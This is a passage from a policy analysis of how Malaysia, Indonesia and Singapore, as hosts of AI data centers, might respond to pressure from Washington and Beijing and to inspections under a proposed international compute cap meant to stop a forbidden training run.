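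Indonesia hosts less AI compute than Malaysia and is still trying to attract both sides. It hosted a Shanghai startup's Blackwell cluster in Jakarta, but its police also raided Megaspeed's local unit at Washington's request. It has signed but not ratified a tariff agreement with the United States, according to Focus Malaysia's *Trade deals in limbo as ASEAN awaits ratification window*. Indonesia is also willing to interrupt foreign digital services. In 2022 it blocked PayPal and the gaming platform Steam because they had not met its licensing rules.

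The three countries are close enough to share a data center market. DayOne, the operator that is dropping Megaspeed, has sites in Singapore, Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, according to Asia Times. All three places are within about 50 kilometers of each other. A chip that responds to a Singaporean server within one millisecond could be in any of them, so inspectors could not use a simple timing check to determine which country has jurisdiction.

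### What moves a host

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it works |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting a company | Washington | The same day |
| Withholding future chips | Washington | Days for lenders, months for computing |
| Raising tariffs | Washington | Usually months |
| Blocking trade | Beijing | Days to weeks |
| Withdrawing investment and tenants | Beijing | Months |
| Offering or reducing military cooperation | Mainly Washington | Months to years |
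| Cutting power or water | The host itself | Minutes to hours |

**Revenue and jobs** give a host reason to keep every customer. Malaysian data center construction contracts reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, according to Tan. But much of a data center's cost goes to imported chips, and a finished data center employs few people. Losing a single Chinese tenant would therefore hurt its landlord and lenders much more than the national economy. A halt to new construction, however, would affect many Malaysian companies.

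Access to future chips explains most of what happened in November. The prospect of losing that access frightens lenders immediately, which gives the government a reason to act against a current tenant.

American tariffs could do broader damage. Malaysia exported RM199 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If none of these goods were exempt, a tariff of 28% instead of 19% would add about RM18 billion a year in duties, roughly the value of all the data center construction contracts of 2026. However, a tariff that takes months to impose would be useful mainly as a threat.

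Beijing can put the most pressure on all three countries through trade, because China is their largest trading partner. It could hold up their exports at customs almost as quickly as it blocked Nexperia's chips. In November it publicly threatened Washington rather than the host countries, perhaps because Chinese companies still wanted to rent compute there. If Malaysia seized a ByteDance cluster during a breakout, Beijing would have less reason to hold back.

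Security ties matter most in Singapore, which lets American ships and aircraft use its bases. Malaysia and Indonesia are allied with neither side, though both have maritime disputes with China. These relationships change too slowly to decide a dispute over a training run, but they affect whose warnings a government believes.

Shortages of power and water can count against any foreign tenant. Voters may accept new pylons more readily for a data center that serves local banks than for one that trains a foreign company's model. A government could also cite a shortage as a politically neutral reason to close a site used by ByteDance or Microsoft.

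### Research on hedging between cloud companies

Southeast Asian governments have hedged fairly successfully between American and Chinese cloud companies, according to *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall* (Yang and Li, 2025). The paper uses case studies of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud in five countries from 2015 to 2024 to examine why governments let companies they distrusted run important infrastructure.

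According to Yang and Li, the Chinese companies obtained extensive certification and built cloud services under local control to gain acceptance. They also formed partnerships that gave local interests a stake in the companies' survival, and legally separated their foreign businesses from China. The host governments used data rules that had looked like barriers as bargaining tools. They demanded audits and local data storage, traded market access for investment and training, and brought the foreign companies into local business networks.

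Alibaba's growth suggests the strategy worked. Its share of the Southeast Asian cloud market rose from 3.7% in 2018 to 15.2% in 2023, and Chinese providers came to have more data centers in the region than their American competitors. Yang and Li also cite a 2024 study that found Chinese technology companies in Indonesia responded mainly to the local market rather than to state directives.

This evidence is only a limited guide to a breakout. Both companies succeeded, so the cases cannot show how often the strategy fails. A separate legal entity may also satisfy a data regulator without stopping Beijing from giving orders to the parent company. Most importantly, the study period ended before Washington tried to control who could rent chips in the region. A host has much less choice between two cloud companies when both need Nvidia chips than when each can supply its own service.

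*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's professed neutrality as part of its appeal to both sides. For advanced chips, that neutrality now depends on American permission. Kenanga expects demand in Malaysia to shift toward American customers and operators without links to China. If it does, Malaysia will have less to lose by stopping a Chinese training run and more by stopping an American one.

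### Three roles for a host under a compute cap

As a full party to the agreement, Malaysia would register its clusters, let inspectors in and have a vote on the rules. It would probably want a guaranteed supply of chips, protection from sudden unilateral restrictions, compensation for wrongful shutdowns and a national limit high enough for its own plans. That last demand could be difficult to meet because Malaysia's 12.3 GW of secured electricity is about half the capacity of all the AI compute American firms owned at the end of 2025.

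Full membership would be the most useful arrangement for stopping a breakout, because Malaysian police could enforce Malaysian law without waiting for a foreign request. But a host with a vote could delay a decision while both great powers lobbied it. Ratification might also be slow, since neither Malaysia nor Indonesia promptly ratified its trade agreement with the United States.

Malaysia could instead accept inspections without joining the agreement. The United States and China would write the rules, and data centers in Malaysia would have to admit inspectors to receive chips. Similarly, India and Pakistan have not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accept inspections at particular reactors. A host would want chips, payment for the disruption and a promise that inspectors would not collect information about its own companies.

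This could start sooner than full membership, and inspectors might detect a forbidden run just as early. Stopping the run would be harder, because inspectors have no police powers. Under the agreement, Malaysia would have to commit in advance to closing a site within hours, and a law would have to protect the operator from its customer's lawsuits. Malaysians who already thought the 2025 trade agreement was one-sided would probably object to enforcing rules their government had no part in writing.

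A host country outside the draft agreement would have no duty to count chips, admit inspectors or close a site. If the agreement capped compute by territory, firms that had reached their limit at home might pay extra to use the host's data centers. The host could help a breakout by not checking how its data centers were used. Members of the agreement could refuse to sell it more chips, but that would come too late to stop a run already under way.

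An outsider might still block a breakout for its own reasons. Malaysia gave its advice on blacklisted companies without a treaty in force, and it could close a site if Washington threatened its lenders and exports. But in November, Malaysia declined to investigate Speedmatrix, then advised data centers to drop it 14 days later, and DayOne is taking much longer to remove it. Malaysia would also face pressure from Beijing, and it might ask each side for a better offer while the run continued.

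The three countries would probably agree to site inspections sooner than they would become full members, but negotiators would need the same commitment from all three. If Malaysia admitted inspectors and Indonesia did not, a firm could build its next cluster in Batam instead of Johor.
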